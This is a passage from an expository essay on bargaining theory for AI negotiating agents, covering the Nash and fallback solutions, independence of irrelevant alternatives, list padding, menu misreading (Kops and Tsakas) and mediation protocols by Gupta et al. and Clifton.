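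Nash's proof fails at two steps for a finite list of contracts. First, it uses a coin toss between deals to show that only one deal can have the largest product of gains. Xu and Yoshihara (2020), in *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, give the example of three contracts worth (3, 12), (6, 6) and (9, 4), which all have a product of 36. Second, the proof rescales the gains so that the winning deal is worth (1, 1), then uses convexity to show that no feasible deal has gains adding up to more than 2. If (6, 6) is rescaled to (1, 1), the contract worth (3, 12) becomes (0.5, 2), and its gains add up to 2.5.

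The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions may not exist, since a short list need not contain a contract that gives the parties equal fractions of their best gains or one that gives them equal gains. Galeotti and colleagues use a version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for finite lists, which picks the contract that makes the smaller of the two fractions as large as possible. With whole-number prices and a floor of 105, the price of 106.67 is unavailable, and 106 and 107 tie under this version.

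### Keeping the product of gains

The Nash solution adapts better to finite lists. Mariotti (1998), in *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite*, characterises it for collections of problems that include finite lists or consist only of them. On a list, the rule picks every contract with the largest product of gains. Because contracts can tie, IIA takes the form Wakker stated for a single chooser, which requires that if contracts are removed and some of the chosen ones remain, the rule picks exactly those.

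Xu and Yoshihara sketch a proof that does without convexity. They let the parties throw away utility, but the steps also work on a bare list:

1. Take two contracts with the same product, (3, 12) and (6, 6). Halving the second party's gains turns them into (3, 6) and (6, 3), which are mirror images. By efficiency and symmetry the rule picks both, and by scale invariance it picks both in the original units.
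2. Add a contract with a smaller product, (6, 5). Efficiency excludes it, because (6, 6) is better for the second party and no worse for the first. By IIA, the rule still picks both of the others.
3. Remove (6, 6). By IIA, the rule now picks (3, 12) alone. So (3, 12) beats (6, 5), even though the first party prefers (6, 5).

The same argument works for any two contracts with different products, so a contract with a smaller product can never win.

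Mariotti also derives the Nash solution without IIA, replacing it with a fairness condition that goes back to the philosopher Patrick Suppes and to Sen. The condition rules out a contract if another on the list is better than its mirror image, in which the two parties' gains are swapped. "Better" means at least as good for both parties and better for one. For example, the contracts (2, 8) and (5, 4) have products 16 and 20. Scale invariance lets us halve the second party's gains, which gives (2, 4) and (5, 2). The mirror image of the first is (4, 2), and (5, 2) is better, so the first contract is ruled out. Whenever two contracts have different products, we can choose units that rule out the one with the smaller product in this way. Someone who dislikes IIA because of the price floor therefore has to reject this condition too, or give up scale invariance.

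Other theorists have tried to keep a single answer. Xu and Yoshihara describe a 1996 proposal by Conley and Wilkie that starts with the deal that would be the Nash solution if lotteries were available, draws a line from no deal to that point, and takes the last feasible point on the line. If the contracts are worth (1, 36), (2, 18) and (36, 1), the solution with lotteries is (18.5, 18.5), and the last feasible point on the line to it is (2, 2). To reach (2, 2), the parties would have to sign the contract worth (2, 18) and then destroy 16 of the second party's gain. Galeotti and colleagues set this proposal aside for their own finite lists because their bargainers can't dispose of gains, and a principal is unlikely to want an agent to do so.

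The product rule still passes every removal test, and so does any other rule that maximises a fixed score, even an arbitrary one. For example, two agents that always sign the contract whose title comes first alphabetically would pass.

Ties complicate removal tests. If the buyer in the price example valued the item at 111, the whole-number prices of 105 and 106 would both have a product of 30. Agents that always take the lower of two tied prices still pass. Agents that break ties at random may seem inconsistent between runs, although they follow the same rule each time.

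### Fallback bargaining

Calculating a product requires numbers for how much each party values each contract, but an agent may know only how its principal would rank them. Fallback bargaining, which Brams and Kilgour named in 2001, needs only the two rankings. Each party starts a list with its favourite contract. If the two favourites differ, each party adds its second favourite, then its third, and so on until some contract is on both lists.

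de Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, give an equivalent definition. A contract's score for a party is the number of contracts on the list that the party ranks below it. The rule picks the contract whose lower score is highest, and there may again be ties.

They prove that, for two parties, only this rule satisfies five axioms. They also assume that the rule ignores the names of the contracts, which party is which, and how the parties rank contracts that aren't on the list. The axioms are:

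- Efficiency.
- Attraction: if someone adds a contract that is worse for both parties than one of the chosen contracts, the rule now picks exactly those of its earlier choices that both parties prefer to the new contract.
- No better compromise: if the rule picks both x and y, the list contains no contract that both parties rank between them.
- Removing an alternative: if someone removes a contract that was not the only choice, the rule still picks at least one of its earlier choices.
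- Symmetry: if the rule picks both x and y, and it would drop x after the removal of some third contract, then it would also drop y after the removal of some third contract.

The fourth axiom is equivalent to IIA for a rule that always picks one contract, so fallback bargaining can violate IIA only because it allows ties. The third axiom distinguishes fallback bargaining from a points vote, which adds up the two parties' scores. When the parties rank the contracts in opposite orders, every contract has the same total, so a points vote selects them all.

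Self-interested play also supports the rule. In a game that Anbarci analysed, the parties take turns to propose a contract. If the other party refuses, that contract comes off the list for good, and the last one left is binding. Players who look ahead end up with a contract that fallback bargaining would pick. De Clippel and Eliaz note in *Reason-Based Choice* (2009), an earlier version of their paper, that the game resembles a procedure that the US Federal Mediation and Conciliation Service recommends to disputing parties.

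### How an unchosen contract breaks a tie

Suppose party 1 prefers contract x and party 2 prefers contract y. Each contract is the worst on the list for one party, so the two tie. A third contract, z, can make x the only choice in two ways.

| Party 1's ranking | Party 2's ranking | Scores of x | Scores of y | Scores of z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, y | y, x | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | – | x or y |
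| x, z, y | y, x, z | 2 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 0 | x |
| z, x, y | y, x, z | 1 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 2 and 0 | x |

In the second row, both parties rank z below x, but party 1 still prefers z to y. For example, z might be x plus a fee that both parties help pay to a third party. Party 1 can now say that y is its worst contract, while x is no longer party 2's worst. Adding an option that is clearly worse than x, but not clearly worse than y, makes people more likely to choose x, which psychologists call the attraction effect.

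In the third row, z is party 1's favourite and party 2's least favourite, so x becomes the middle option for both. This is the compromise effect. When the options are prices, 104 and 106 tie if they are the only ones on the list. Adding 108 makes 106 the choice, and adding 102 instead makes 104 the choice.

In a single agent, either effect would violate property beta.

Any rule based on rankings alone has some version of this problem, not just fallback bargaining. *The Ordinal Egalitarian Solution for Finite Choice Sets*, by Conley and Wilkie, shows that no solution on a finite domain that depends only on the parties' rankings and treats them symmetrically can satisfy both efficiency and IIA. The second row of the table shows why. Symmetry requires a tie on a list of just x and y, and also on a list of just y and z. On the full list, efficiency excludes z. If the rule picked y there, IIA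 would make y the only choice from y and z, which contradicts the tie between them. So the rule must pick x alone. But then IIA makes x the only choice from x and y, which contradicts the other tie.

### What human pairs do

Galeotti and colleagues tested both effects by giving pairs of people two minutes to chat and agree on one contract from a list. Both people knew all the payoffs, and they got nothing from a list if they failed to agree. With only (40, 60) and (60, 40) available, 46 per cent of pairs agreed on each, and the rest didn't agree. Adding (80, 20), which makes (60, 40) the compromise, raised the share of pairs agreeing on (60, 40) to 55 per cent in one experiment and 54 per cent in a second. Adding (50, 30), which is worse for both people than (60, 40), raised that share to 52 per cent in both experiments, but neither increase to 52 per cent was statistically significant on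 its own.

Fallback bargaining predicts the direction of these shifts, but they are far smaller than a move from a tie to a certain choice. The amounts of money also mattered. When the contracts were (40, 120) and (60, 60), about 92 per cent of pairs in the first experiment chose the equal one, although the amounts in the other have a larger product. No contract that the researchers added to this list significantly raised the share of the contract it was meant to favour. With (40, 120) and (65, 55) on the list, adding (55, 45) raised the share of (65, 55) from 75 to 88 per cent. But when (50, 50) was added instead, 14 per cent of pairs chose it, even though it leaves both people worse off than (65, 55).

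Some evidence suggests that an extra contract helps people resolve an impasse. In the first experiment, pairs agreed about 13 per cent faster when the list included a contract meant to create a compromise effect, and about 9 per cent faster when it included one meant to create an attraction effect.

### Prices in whole numbers

The seller and the buyer rank prices in opposite orders, so fallback bargaining picks the middle price on the list, or the middle two if the number of prices is even. The table compares fallback bargaining with the product rule and the finite version of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

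| Prices on the list | Largest product | Kalai-Smorodinsky, finite version | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers from 100 to 110 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| Whole numbers from 105 to 110 | 105 | 106 or 107 | 107 or 108 |
| 100, and whole numbers from 105 to 110 | 105 | 105 | 107 |
| Whole numbers from 100 to 110, and half-units above 105 | 105 | 105 | 106 or 106.50 |
| Whole numbers from 100 to 105, then every cent up to 110 | 105 | 105 | 107.47 or 107.48 |

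The floor moves the fallback price from 105 to 107 or 108, even though each single removal satisfies the fourth axiom. If we remove 100, the list has ten prices, and 105 ties with 106. If we then remove 101, 106 is the only choice. The axiom allows this because 106 was one of the two choices before the removal. Once 104 is removed, 105 is at the bottom of the seller's list, and 107 ties with 108. In Anbarci's game, the price is then 107 if the seller's agent makes the first proposal and 108 if the buyer's agent does.

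The third row shows a problem with using restricted IIA as common ground. With 100 still on the list, restricted IIA requires the price to stay at 105, but fallback bargaining moves it to 107. Agents that bargain over a list and know only how their principals rank it may therefore fail the condition while following a coherent rule.

The last two rows only add prices within the existing range from 100 to 110, yet the agreement moves by as much as 2.48 in the seller's favour. The rule measures how far apart prices are only by their positions on the list, and a price's position depends on how many other prices are listed on each side of it.

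Writing down every possible price does not solve this. In *Bargaining over a finite set of alternatives* (2007), Kıbrıs and Sertel show that fallback bargaining, which they call the "unanimity compromise", is one of only two rules that satisfy a basic set of properties on finite lists. They then allow countably infinite lists and find that no rule can both pick a finite set of options and ignore the options' names. Suppose the list contains every fractional price strictly between 100 and 110. We can stretch the scale so that each price moves up a little but the order stays the same. Both parties' rankings then look the same as before, so a rule that ignores names and picks one price must also pick the higher price that replaced it, then the next, without end.

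### Padding the list

De Clippel and Eliaz say their theory can describe either one person torn between two criteria, such as the price and size of a flat, or two parties who have to agree. They think the attraction and no-better-compromise axioms describe how most people behave when choosing alone. For bargaining, they think the axioms also have normative appeal, because they suggest how the parties can resolve an impasse.

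The distinction between one agent's choices and an agreement between two agents seems right. Two parties stuck between x and y need a way to choose, and asking which contract ranks lower on either party's list is at least as reasonable as tossing a coin. If a tester adds a decoy to one language model's menu and the model's choice shifts, the tester has reason to suspect a fault. When an agreement between two agents shifts in the same way, the cause may be a sensible rule applied to two stable rankings.

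The reply is that such a rule invites manipulation. Party 1 can get its preferred choice between x and y by drafting z, a contract that takes almost no effort to write and that nobody will sign. A seller's agent can raise the price by listing more prices above 105, and an agent that writes contracts in seconds could add hundreds. Under the product rule, an added contract can affect the outcome only if the parties choose it or it ties with their choice.

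Some kinds of padding are easy to prevent. Fallback bargaining ignores what happens without a deal, so a list of whole-number prices from 90 to 120 gives 105, while a list from 90 to 130 gives 110, at which the buyer gains nothing. The parties can fix this by striking out the prices that either would refuse. They can also strike out every contract that is worse for both than another one on the list. De Clippel and Eliaz point out that the rule then no longer shows the attraction effect, though it still shows the compromise effect. But neither change removes the half-unit prices, because every price between 100 and 110 is efficient and acceptable to both sides.

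A marketplace could instead require evenly spaced prices. This works when contracts differ only in price, but there is no obvious way to space contracts that also differ in length, warranty and delivery date. Letting both sides pad the list isn't much better, because the agreement would then favour whoever added more contracts.

Besides being vulnerable to padding, a rule that ignores amounts can pick a contract that is worth little to both sides. If the contracts are worth (100, 1), (50, 50) and (1, 100), the middle one is a natural compromise, but fallback bargaining would also pick it if it were worth (2, 2). De Clippel and Eliaz suggest scoring each contract by how much better it is than the contracts below it, instead of counting them. This takes account of amounts, but the score is a sum over whatever is on the list, so extra entries can still change the result.

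The manipulation objection is therefore strong wherever a party or its agent can add contracts to the list. In that setting, a fixed score such as the product of the parties' gains is the better standard, provided that the parties can put credible numbers on those gains. The objection is much weaker when a third party wrote the list before the talks and the agents know only their principals' rankings.

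Even then, fallback bargaining doesn't allow every shift. De Clippel and Eliaz work out which patterns of choice are compatible with the rule when an observer sees the agreements but not the rankings. If three contracts tie in every pair, for example, the rule must select exactly one of them when all three are on the list. When the rankings are known, as they are for prices, the rule also fixes the direction of the shift. Adding 108 to a list of 104 and 106 can move the agreement to 106, but agents that respond by settling on 104 are not following this rule.

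## The option set of a learned agent

All the conditions so far compare one feasible set with another, so somebody has to specify both sets. This is easy in the price example, where the set is every price from 100 to 110 and a floor removes some of them. But an agent that negotiates in ordinary language starts with an instruction such as "buy this as cheaply as you can", a few documents and the other side's messages, and it has to work out which deals are possible.

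The possible deals also change as the agents talk. If the seller's agent refuses to go below 108, the buyer's agent may ask for free delivery, a longer warranty or sixty days to pay, which perhaps nobody had in mind when the talks began. The agents can also word each contract in countless ways. The disagreement point is itself an estimate, because the buyer's agent has to guess what the seller will do if the talks fail and infer its own principal's wishes from a few sentences.

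A tester who sees the agreement change may therefore not know what bargaining problem the agents thought they were solving. Two options that looked the same to the tester may have differed in a way that mattered. The agent may also have learned something from the new list of options, or misunderstood it.

### When two options are the same

In one of Amartya Sen's examples, a polite guest takes an apple from a basket of two, but takes nothing when only one apple is left. If we describe her options as "an apple" and "nothing", she violates contraction consistency, because she chooses an apple from the larger menu and rejects it on the smaller one. If we instead distinguish "the last apple" from "an apple, leaving one for someone else", the two menus offer different things and her choices don't violate the condition.

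The second description is clearly better, since she cares about leaving one. But redescribing options this way can excuse any behaviour. Suppose a buyer's agent picks the one-year contract when offered one, two or three years, but picks the two-year contract when the three-year one is removed. Its developer could claim that "one year, when three years is also on offer" is a different option from "one year, when it isn't". If every option's description includes the menu it came from, no option appears on two menus, and every possible agent satisfies the weak axiom.

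The philosopher John Broome proposed limiting such redescription by distinguishing two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. For an agent with a principal, a natural version is that two contracts count as different options only if the principal has a reason to care which one she gets. A price of 108 with an immediate rebate of 3 is then the same option as a price of 105. If the buyer has to post a form and wait two months for the rebate, the contract is a different and worse option.

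This rule requires judgement, especially about legal wording. Courts differ on whether a promise of "best efforts" binds a supplier more tightly than one of "reasonable efforts". An agent that treats them as different could be drawing a distinction its principal would want, and a tester who records only the price and delivery date would wrongly call its choices erratic.

Treating one contract as two can also cost a principal money. Suppose the list contains prices of 104 and 106, which tie under fallback bargaining, and the seller's agent adds a clone, the 106 contract in different words. If both agents treat the two versions as equally good, 104 still ties with 106. But if the buyer's agent ranks the reworded version even slightly lower, the original 106 contract has one contract below it in each agent's ranking, while 104 is still last in the seller's. Fallback bargaining then selects only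 the original 106 contract.

As with reference points, it makes sense to specify before the test which attributes count, such as what each party pays, receives and owes in each possible situation.

But nobody can derive that list from the agent's choices. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. He calls purely internal consistency an essentially confused idea. This seems right about the guest, whose choices look inconsistent until we know her manners. The problem is less serious for a negotiating agent than for a person, because the agent works for somebody who can say in advance which norms it should follow. If no principal or operator asked the agent to leave the last apple, a tester can reasonably ask why it does so.

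### What a menu reveals

The game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant. The waiter offers salmon or steak, and the diner orders salmon. The waiter then says that the kitchen also has snails and frogs' legs. The diner detests both, but he changes his order to steak because a kitchen that can prepare such dishes can probably cook a steak well.

A made-up example shows that the diner is choosing sensibly. Suppose he values salmon at 6 from any kitchen, and steak at 10 from a good kitchen and 0 from a bad one. Before he hears the menu, he thinks the two kinds of kitchen are equally likely. He also believes that four in ten good kitchens serve snails, but only one in ten bad ones do. If the menu has no snails, he puts the chance of a good kitchen at 40 per cent, so steak is worth 4 to him and he orders salmon. If it has snails, he puts the chance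 at 80 per cent, so steak is worth 8 and he orders it, though his tastes have not changed.

Sen gives a similar example. You accept tea at the home of someone you barely know, but if he offers you a choice of tea or cocaine, you go home, because the extra option changes what you believe about him.

An added option can also save the agent some thinking without telling it anything about the other side. The forum thread *Must humans obey the Axiom of Irrelevant Alternatives?* begins with a choice between two bets. One pays £10 if 1 + 1 = 2, and the other pays £30 if the smallest prime factor of 1,019,489 ends in 1. The thread's author puts the chance of winning the second bet at slightly under 25 per cent and takes the first. Adding a third bet, which pays £20 if 1,019,489 = 71 × 83 × 173, gives the agent a factorisation to check. Multiplying three numbers is much easier than factoring a large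 one. The equation is correct, so the smallest prime factor is 71 and the £30 bet is certain to win.

Contracts can also contain hints of this kind. If a third offer reads "105, installation included", the agent may realise that the other two exclude installation. It could have worked this out from the original documents, so its first choice may have been careless, but changing that choice is an improvement.

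One comment in the thread suggests separating learning from inconsistency by letting the agent read all the options first, then varying which of them it may choose. If the waiter says that the kitchen makes snails but has sold out tonight, the diner should order steak. A guest who learns that the cocaine has run out should still go home. If the agent has read every option and its choice between two of them still changes with which others are available, what the third option revealed can't explain the change.

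The thread's author claims that every physical way of offering a menu leaks information. Commenters reply that a menu of options the agent has already seen need not, which seems correct if the tester also deals with two complications:

- The removal may itself be informative. If a supplier withdraws a three-year contract, the buyer's agent may suspect that the supplier is in financial trouble. The tester can avoid this by removing options at random and telling the agent so.
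- The agent may read an option without drawing the inference. It could see the equation and not check it until the second time, so the tester should ask for a decision on the full list before removing anything.

The politeness example survives this test. The guest still leaves the last apple after seeing every basket, because her choice depends on a norm. The tester then has to ask whether the principal would endorse that norm and whether it explains the agent's other choices.

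In bargaining, it matters who imposed a restriction. Suppose the seller announces that she won't go below 105, and the buyer's agent infers that her cost is 104 instead of 100. An even split is now 107, so an agent that follows the Nash solution may accept that price. In whole numbers, this is hard to distinguish from an agent that follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which moves to about 106.67 because the buyer has lost opportunities. If the floor is instead set by a law that ignores the seller's costs, the agent has no reason to revise its estimate. The Nash agent should then stay at 105, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky agent should still move to about 106.67.

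### Misreading the menu

An agent with stable preferences can also make odd choices because it has misunderstood which options are available. Kops and Tsakas (2026) model this in *Choice via AI*. In their example, a user asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation, and the AI recommends one from a political science journal because its idea of economics is broader than hers.

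They start with a finite set X of options. For every menu S, which can be any non-empty part of X, the agent makes one recommendation, c(S). This need not be on the menu. The model explains the recommendations with two hidden components:

- An interpretation operator I turns each menu S into the menu I(S) that the agent takes it to be. I(S) may leave out items in S and include items that S doesn't contain.
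- A strict ranking orders all the options in X. The agent recommends the highest-ranked item in I(S).

The only restriction on I is monotonicity: if S ⊆ T, then I(S) ⊆ I(T). An agent may misunderstand both "economics" and "social science", but it must count everything it considers economics as social science too. Kops and Tsakas regard this as the least that training should achieve.

#### No Shifted Cycles

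They prove that recommendations fit this model if and only if they satisfy one condition, No Shifted Cycles. For different options x₁, …, xₙ₊₁, it is:

Suppose Sᵢ ⊂ Tᵢ and c(Sᵢ) = xᵢ for every i from 1 to n + 1, and c(Tᵢ) = xᵢ₊₁ for every i from 1 to n. Then c(Tₙ₊₁) ≠ x₁.

If the agent recommends x₁ from the small menu S₁, it must have x₁ in mind, so x₁ is in I(S₁) and, by monotonicity, in I(T₁). If it also recommends x₂ from T₁, it must rank x₂ above x₁. By the same reasoning, it must rank x₃ above x₂, and so on up to xₙ₊₁. Recommending x₁ from Tₙ₊₁ would then require it to rank x₁ above xₙ₊₁, which would complete a cycle that no ranking allows.

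The proof in the other direction constructs the two hidden components from the recommendations:

1. For each menu T, let I(T) contain everything the agent recommends from T or from any smaller menu within it. This I is monotone, since enlarging T only adds to the menus within it.
2. Place x above y if the agent recommends x from some menu whose interpretation contains y.
3. No Shifted Cycles ensures that these comparisons contain no cycle, so some strict ranking agrees with all of them.
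4. The recommendation from T is in I(T) and ranks above everything else there, as the model requires.

The agent that failed property alpha took the one-year contract from the full menu of three, but the two-year contract from a menu of only those two. Whether misreading can explain this depends on what the agent recommends when the one-year contract is the only item. If it recommends one year, it must also have had one year in mind when it took two years from the menu of two, so it ranks two years above one. But its choice from the full menu ranks one year above two, so the model can't explain its choices. If it recommends two years when only one year is on offer, the model can explain all its choices by supposing that the agent didn't realise the one-year contract was available on the two shorter menus.

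Even when the model fits, the recommendations may leave much of the agent's ranking undetermined. An observer can infer that the agent ranks x above y if it recommends y from one menu and x from a larger menu that contains the first, or if a chain of such comparisons connects x to y. Kops and Tsakas show that no other rankings can be inferred. In one of their examples with three options, the recommendations establish that x is above y, but z could rank anywhere. An agent whose principal agrees with all its recommendations can therefore still have different preferences from the principal, which may matter when a new menu appears.

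#### Double monotonicity

To identify the whole ranking, they strengthen the restriction on I. Double monotonicity requires that I(S) ⊆ I(T) if and only if S ⊆ T, so whenever the agent thinks that one menu contains another, it is right. Recommendations fit this version of the model exactly when they satisfy three axioms:

- No Binary Cycles: for any three options, the recommendations from the three possible pairs are not all different.
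- C-Contraction Independence: if R ⊂ S ⊂ T and the agent recommends x from both R and T, it also recommends x from S.
- Noticeable Difference: the agent gives different recommendations for two menus that each contain a single, different item.

C-Contraction Independence is property alpha adjusted for an agent that may misread the menu. Property alpha applies when x is on the smaller menu. Under C-Contraction Independence, the recommendation from R establishes that the agent thinks x is on the smaller menu.

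Kops and Tsakas also show that a doubly monotone interpretation can only rearrange the options' names in a fixed way. The observer can find this rearrangement by offering each item alone, then find the ranking by offering pairs. With eleven whole-number prices, this takes 11 single-item menus and 55 pairs, out of 2,047 possible menus. However, the shortcut assumes the agent satisfies the three axioms, and checking that requires larger menus too.

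Their example of an orderly agent that recommends unavailable options has three items, which could be contracts of one, two and three years. The agent prefers shorter contracts, but it reads one year as two, two as three and three as one.

| Actual menu | Menu as the agent reads it | Recommendation | On the actual menu? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 2 years | No |
| 2 years | 3 years | 3 years | No |
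| 3 years | 1 year | 1 year | No |
| 1 and 2 years | 2 and 3 years | 2 years | Yes |
| 2 and 3 years | 1 and 3 years | 1 year | No |
| 1 and 3 years | 1 and 2 years | 1 year | Yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 years | 1, 2 and 3 years | 1 year | Yes |

The agent satisfies all three axioms, and its choices satisfy the weak axiom if we judge them by the menus it thinks it faces. But four of its seven recommendations are impossible given the actual menus. The other three seem to violate alpha, because the agent chooses one year from the full menu but two years when the only options are one and two.

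A developer might add a filter that blocks any recommendation not on the menu. This would stop the agent from promising its principal a contract that doesn't exist. But it would also hide the four recommendations that best reveal the relabelling, and the remaining three would make the agent's preferences look unstable. The tester should therefore look at the recommendations before the filter removes any.

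#### The grounded case

The last requirement is idempotence, I(I(S)) = I(S), so interpreting a menu a second time changes nothing. The agent in the table violates this requirement, since it reads one year as two and would then read two as three. Together with double monotonicity, idempotence implies I(S) = S, so the agent reads every menu correctly. Kops and Tsakas prove that recommendations fit this case if and only if they satisfy the weak axiom.

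Requiring only that the agent recommend something from the actual menu is too weak without monotonicity. Misreading can explain any pattern of choices, because we can always suppose that the agent noticed only the item it picked, and so we can't infer anything about its ranking from its choices. Redescribing options carries the same danger, since we can't use an explanation that fits every pattern to tell a good agent from a bad one.

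Monotonicity creates the opposite problem. An agent that always recommends something on the menu must recommend the item on every single-item menu. By monotonicity, it then considers every item on every longer menu, so all its choices must satisfy the weak axiom. The model therefore can't describe an agent that notices a contract on a list of five but overlooks it on a list of fifty. This natural mistake would count as inconsistent preference in Kops and Tsakas's model.

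When No Shifted Cycles holds, a reasonable first step is to train the agent to interpret its environment better. This may not solve the problem, because the theorem shows only that the agent acts as if it misread menus and then ranked the options. Some other process could produce the same recommendations.

The theory also requires a finite set of options that the observer already knows and one definite recommendation for each menu, though Kops and Tsakas suggest random choice as an extension. A negotiating agent may invent a contract that nobody had listed, and that contract can be its best choice.

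Finally, the model has one chooser and no counterpart, whereas in a negotiation each agent has its own reading of which options are allowed. Suppose a marketplace forbids prices below 105, and the buyer's agent believes that a rebate of up to 3 is allowed, while the seller's agent does not. If both follow the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, the buyer's agent calculates an effective price of 105.56 and the seller's agent 106.67, although neither has changed its standard. If both follow the Nash solution, they agree on 105 despite the misunderstanding.

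Two agents that follow the same rule and satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) can disagree about which unchosen deals are possible and still reach the same agreement. They must agree on the parties' payoffs and on what happens without a deal, and each agent's set of possible deals must include the one the rule would pick from the two sets combined. This tolerance for disagreement is a practical argument for IIA, and it doesn't depend on whether lost options are bargaining chips.

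### Bargaining from preferred directions

If an agent's numbers for its principal's utility are unreliable, a mediator could try to do without them. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag et al., 2025) proposes a procedure in which the mediator needs to know only each party's favourite deal and the direction in which that party would like to change the current proposal.

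The mediator can get both by asking questions such as "would you prefer this contract to the current one?", to which each party answers yes, no or indifferent. This suits agents that negotiate in language, since a comparison is easier to give than a number. A principal can also check the comparison.

Simply adding up the preferred directions would not work. If the price is 103, the seller wants it to go up and the buyer wants it to go down, so the two directions cancel. They also cancel at 107, so the result depends on where the mediator starts. Gupta and colleagues therefore multiply each direction by the party's distance from its favourite deal. If xₖ is the current proposal, xᵢ* is party i's favourite and dᵢ(xₖ) is its preferred direction, the next proposal is

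xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + αₖ Σᵢ ‖xₖ − xᵢ*‖ dᵢ(xₖ),

where αₖ controls the size of the step. From a price of 103, the seller's favourite of 110 is 7 away and the buyer's favourite of 100 is 3 away, so the price rises. The two pulls balance at 105.

Stretching a party's utility scale unevenly doesn't change the result, as long as the party still ranks the deals in the same order. In the paper's example, two parties choose a number x between 0 and 1 and face costs of x² and (x − 1)², or a cost of 1 each if they fail to agree. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are both 1/2. If we replace x² with x⁴, the first party still prefers smaller numbers, but the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.62. The directions are the same in both cases, so no procedure that uses only directions can always find either solution.

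Whether this invariance is desirable depends on where the numbers came from. If a developer fitted them to a person's comparisons, the exact curve may be an accident of the fitting method, and ignoring it is good. But in Nash's theory the curve represents the party's attitude to risk, so ignoring it withholds that information from the mediator.

Gupta and colleagues assume that the possible deals form a convex set with all the efficient deals in its interior, and that each party's cost function is convex and twice differentiable. For the procedure to reach a resting point from any start, they also require strongly convex, smooth costs and steps that shrink at a suitable rate. They show that the procedure satisfies IIA if it has only one resting point.

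The assumption about the interior makes this result weaker than it sounds. Removing a party's favourite deal leaves that party's best remaining deal on the edge of the set, which violates the assumption. The result therefore covers only removals that leave every party's favourite in place, much as restricted IIA covers only those that leave the ideal point in place. The price example is outside the assumptions because each side's favourite is at an end of the range, but we can still apply the formula. With a floor of 105, the buyer's favourite permitted price becomes 105, and the pulls balance at 107.50, the same price the agents would reach by splitting the permitted range.

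The procedure also depends on how the contract describes its terms. Suppose a supplier wants to deliver every ten days and a shop wants a delivery every two days. The midpoint is a delivery every six days. If the contract instead states the number of deliveries in a 30-day month, the same preferences become 3 and 15, and the midpoint is 9, or one delivery every 3.3 days. The method avoids an arbitrary scale for utility but relies on an arbitrary scale for the contract terms, which an agent that drafts the contract can choose.

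A party can also gain by misreporting its favourite. If one party wants a 12-month contract and the other wants 24 months, the procedure settles on 18. But if the second party answers every question as though it wanted 36 months, the procedure settles on the 24 it actually wants. Gupta and colleagues present their method as robust to exaggerated utilities. This is true when the exaggeration leaves the order of the deals unchanged, but this lie changes the order.

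The formula also does not use the disagreement point. As with fallback bargaining, the mediator first has to remove the deals that either side would refuse, and so needs to know how each party compares them with no deal.

The experiments support the paper's claim about scale. In one, ten simulated agents choose positions on a plane, some wanting to be close together and others further apart. When the researchers square the size of the costs for half the agents, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions shift in that half's favour, while the new procedure's solution stays balanced between the two halves. In another, a mediator divides a fund among 5 to 50 stocks for ten investors, estimating their directions only from comparisons. Accuracy improves as the number of questions per investor at each step rises from 1 to 10,000. Even with few questions, the median result is closer to the exact-direction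 solution than the starting point was, though this is a modest achievement. Neither experiment involves negotiating in words. Both use terms that vary continuously, so the method would be hard to apply to a choice between two liability clauses.

### Agreeing on a model first

Another approach is to have the agents write down the missing feasible set together. Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, proposes that agents with different private models of their situation first agree on a common one, then use it to reach an agreement. A private model might be explicit, or a developer might have to extract it from the behaviour of a trained system. The protocol has four steps:

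1. Each agent reports a model of the game, which it may have distorted.
2. Each decides whether the other's report is close enough to its own to be credible.
3. If both accept, they combine the reports, for example by averaging the payoffs.
4. They apply an agreed solution concept to the combined model. If either refuses, both fall back on what they would have done otherwise.

Clifton illustrates this with a game of chicken in which each agent sees the payoff table with some random error. Without the protocol, each agent plays its part in the equilibrium with the highest total payoff in its own table. A quarter of the time, each table favours the agent that sees it, so neither gives way and they crash. Under the protocol, they average the two tables and play the same equilibrium.

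In the price negotiation, this could save the trade that fails when the seller's agent puts the buyer's value at 124 instead of 110. If the agents average the two figures, they get a value of 117 and a price of 108.50. That price is unfairly high, but both sides gain from the trade.

The buyer's agent now has a reason to report a lower value. If it reports 104, the average falls to 114 and the price to 107. Clifton proposes refusing reports that are too far apart. If the seller's agent rejects any gap above 15, it will accept the honest report of 110 and reject 104. But the buyer's agent can still report 109 and get a price of 108.25. The limit also excludes some honest reports. If the seller's agent had estimated 126, it would reject the honest report because the gap would be 16, and the parties could lose a profitable trade. Clifton accepts that agents that can't verify each other's reports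 will sometimes fail to agree on a model, because occasional refusals discourage lying.

The protocol is useful to a tester mainly because it leaves a written model. The tester can check separately whether the model fits the facts and whether the agents applied their rule to it correctly. To test IIA, the tester can delete an unchosen deal from the agreed model, keep the payoffs fixed, and ask for a new agreement. If the tester deletes the deal before the agents report, any change in the agreement could come from the modelling stage rather than the rule.

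This works only if the written model determines what the agents do. A language model can easily write a plausible payoff table and then bargain on some other basis. Agents can also choose strategically which deals to include. Clifton's example doesn't address this, because its agents can distort only one payoff in a fixed table.

Clifton raises further problems. The agreed model might recommend conflict or omit something important, such as the chance that one side wrongly believes the other has attacked. Training agents to write down utility functions and maximise them in negotiations might lead them to do the same elsewhere, where it could be dangerous. The proposal also assumes agents face the same kinds of situation in deployment as in training, which Clifton calls extremely unrealistic. The evidence for the proposal is a small simulation, so it is best to treat it as a design idea.

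Agents that agree on a model can still disagree about which solution concept to use. Clifton's protocol needs a set of acceptable solution concepts from the start, and developers who train their agents separately may choose different sets. With a floor of 105, two agents that agree on every payoff and every permitted price can still propose different prices, one 105 and the other 106.67.

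## Agents of different principals that follow different standards

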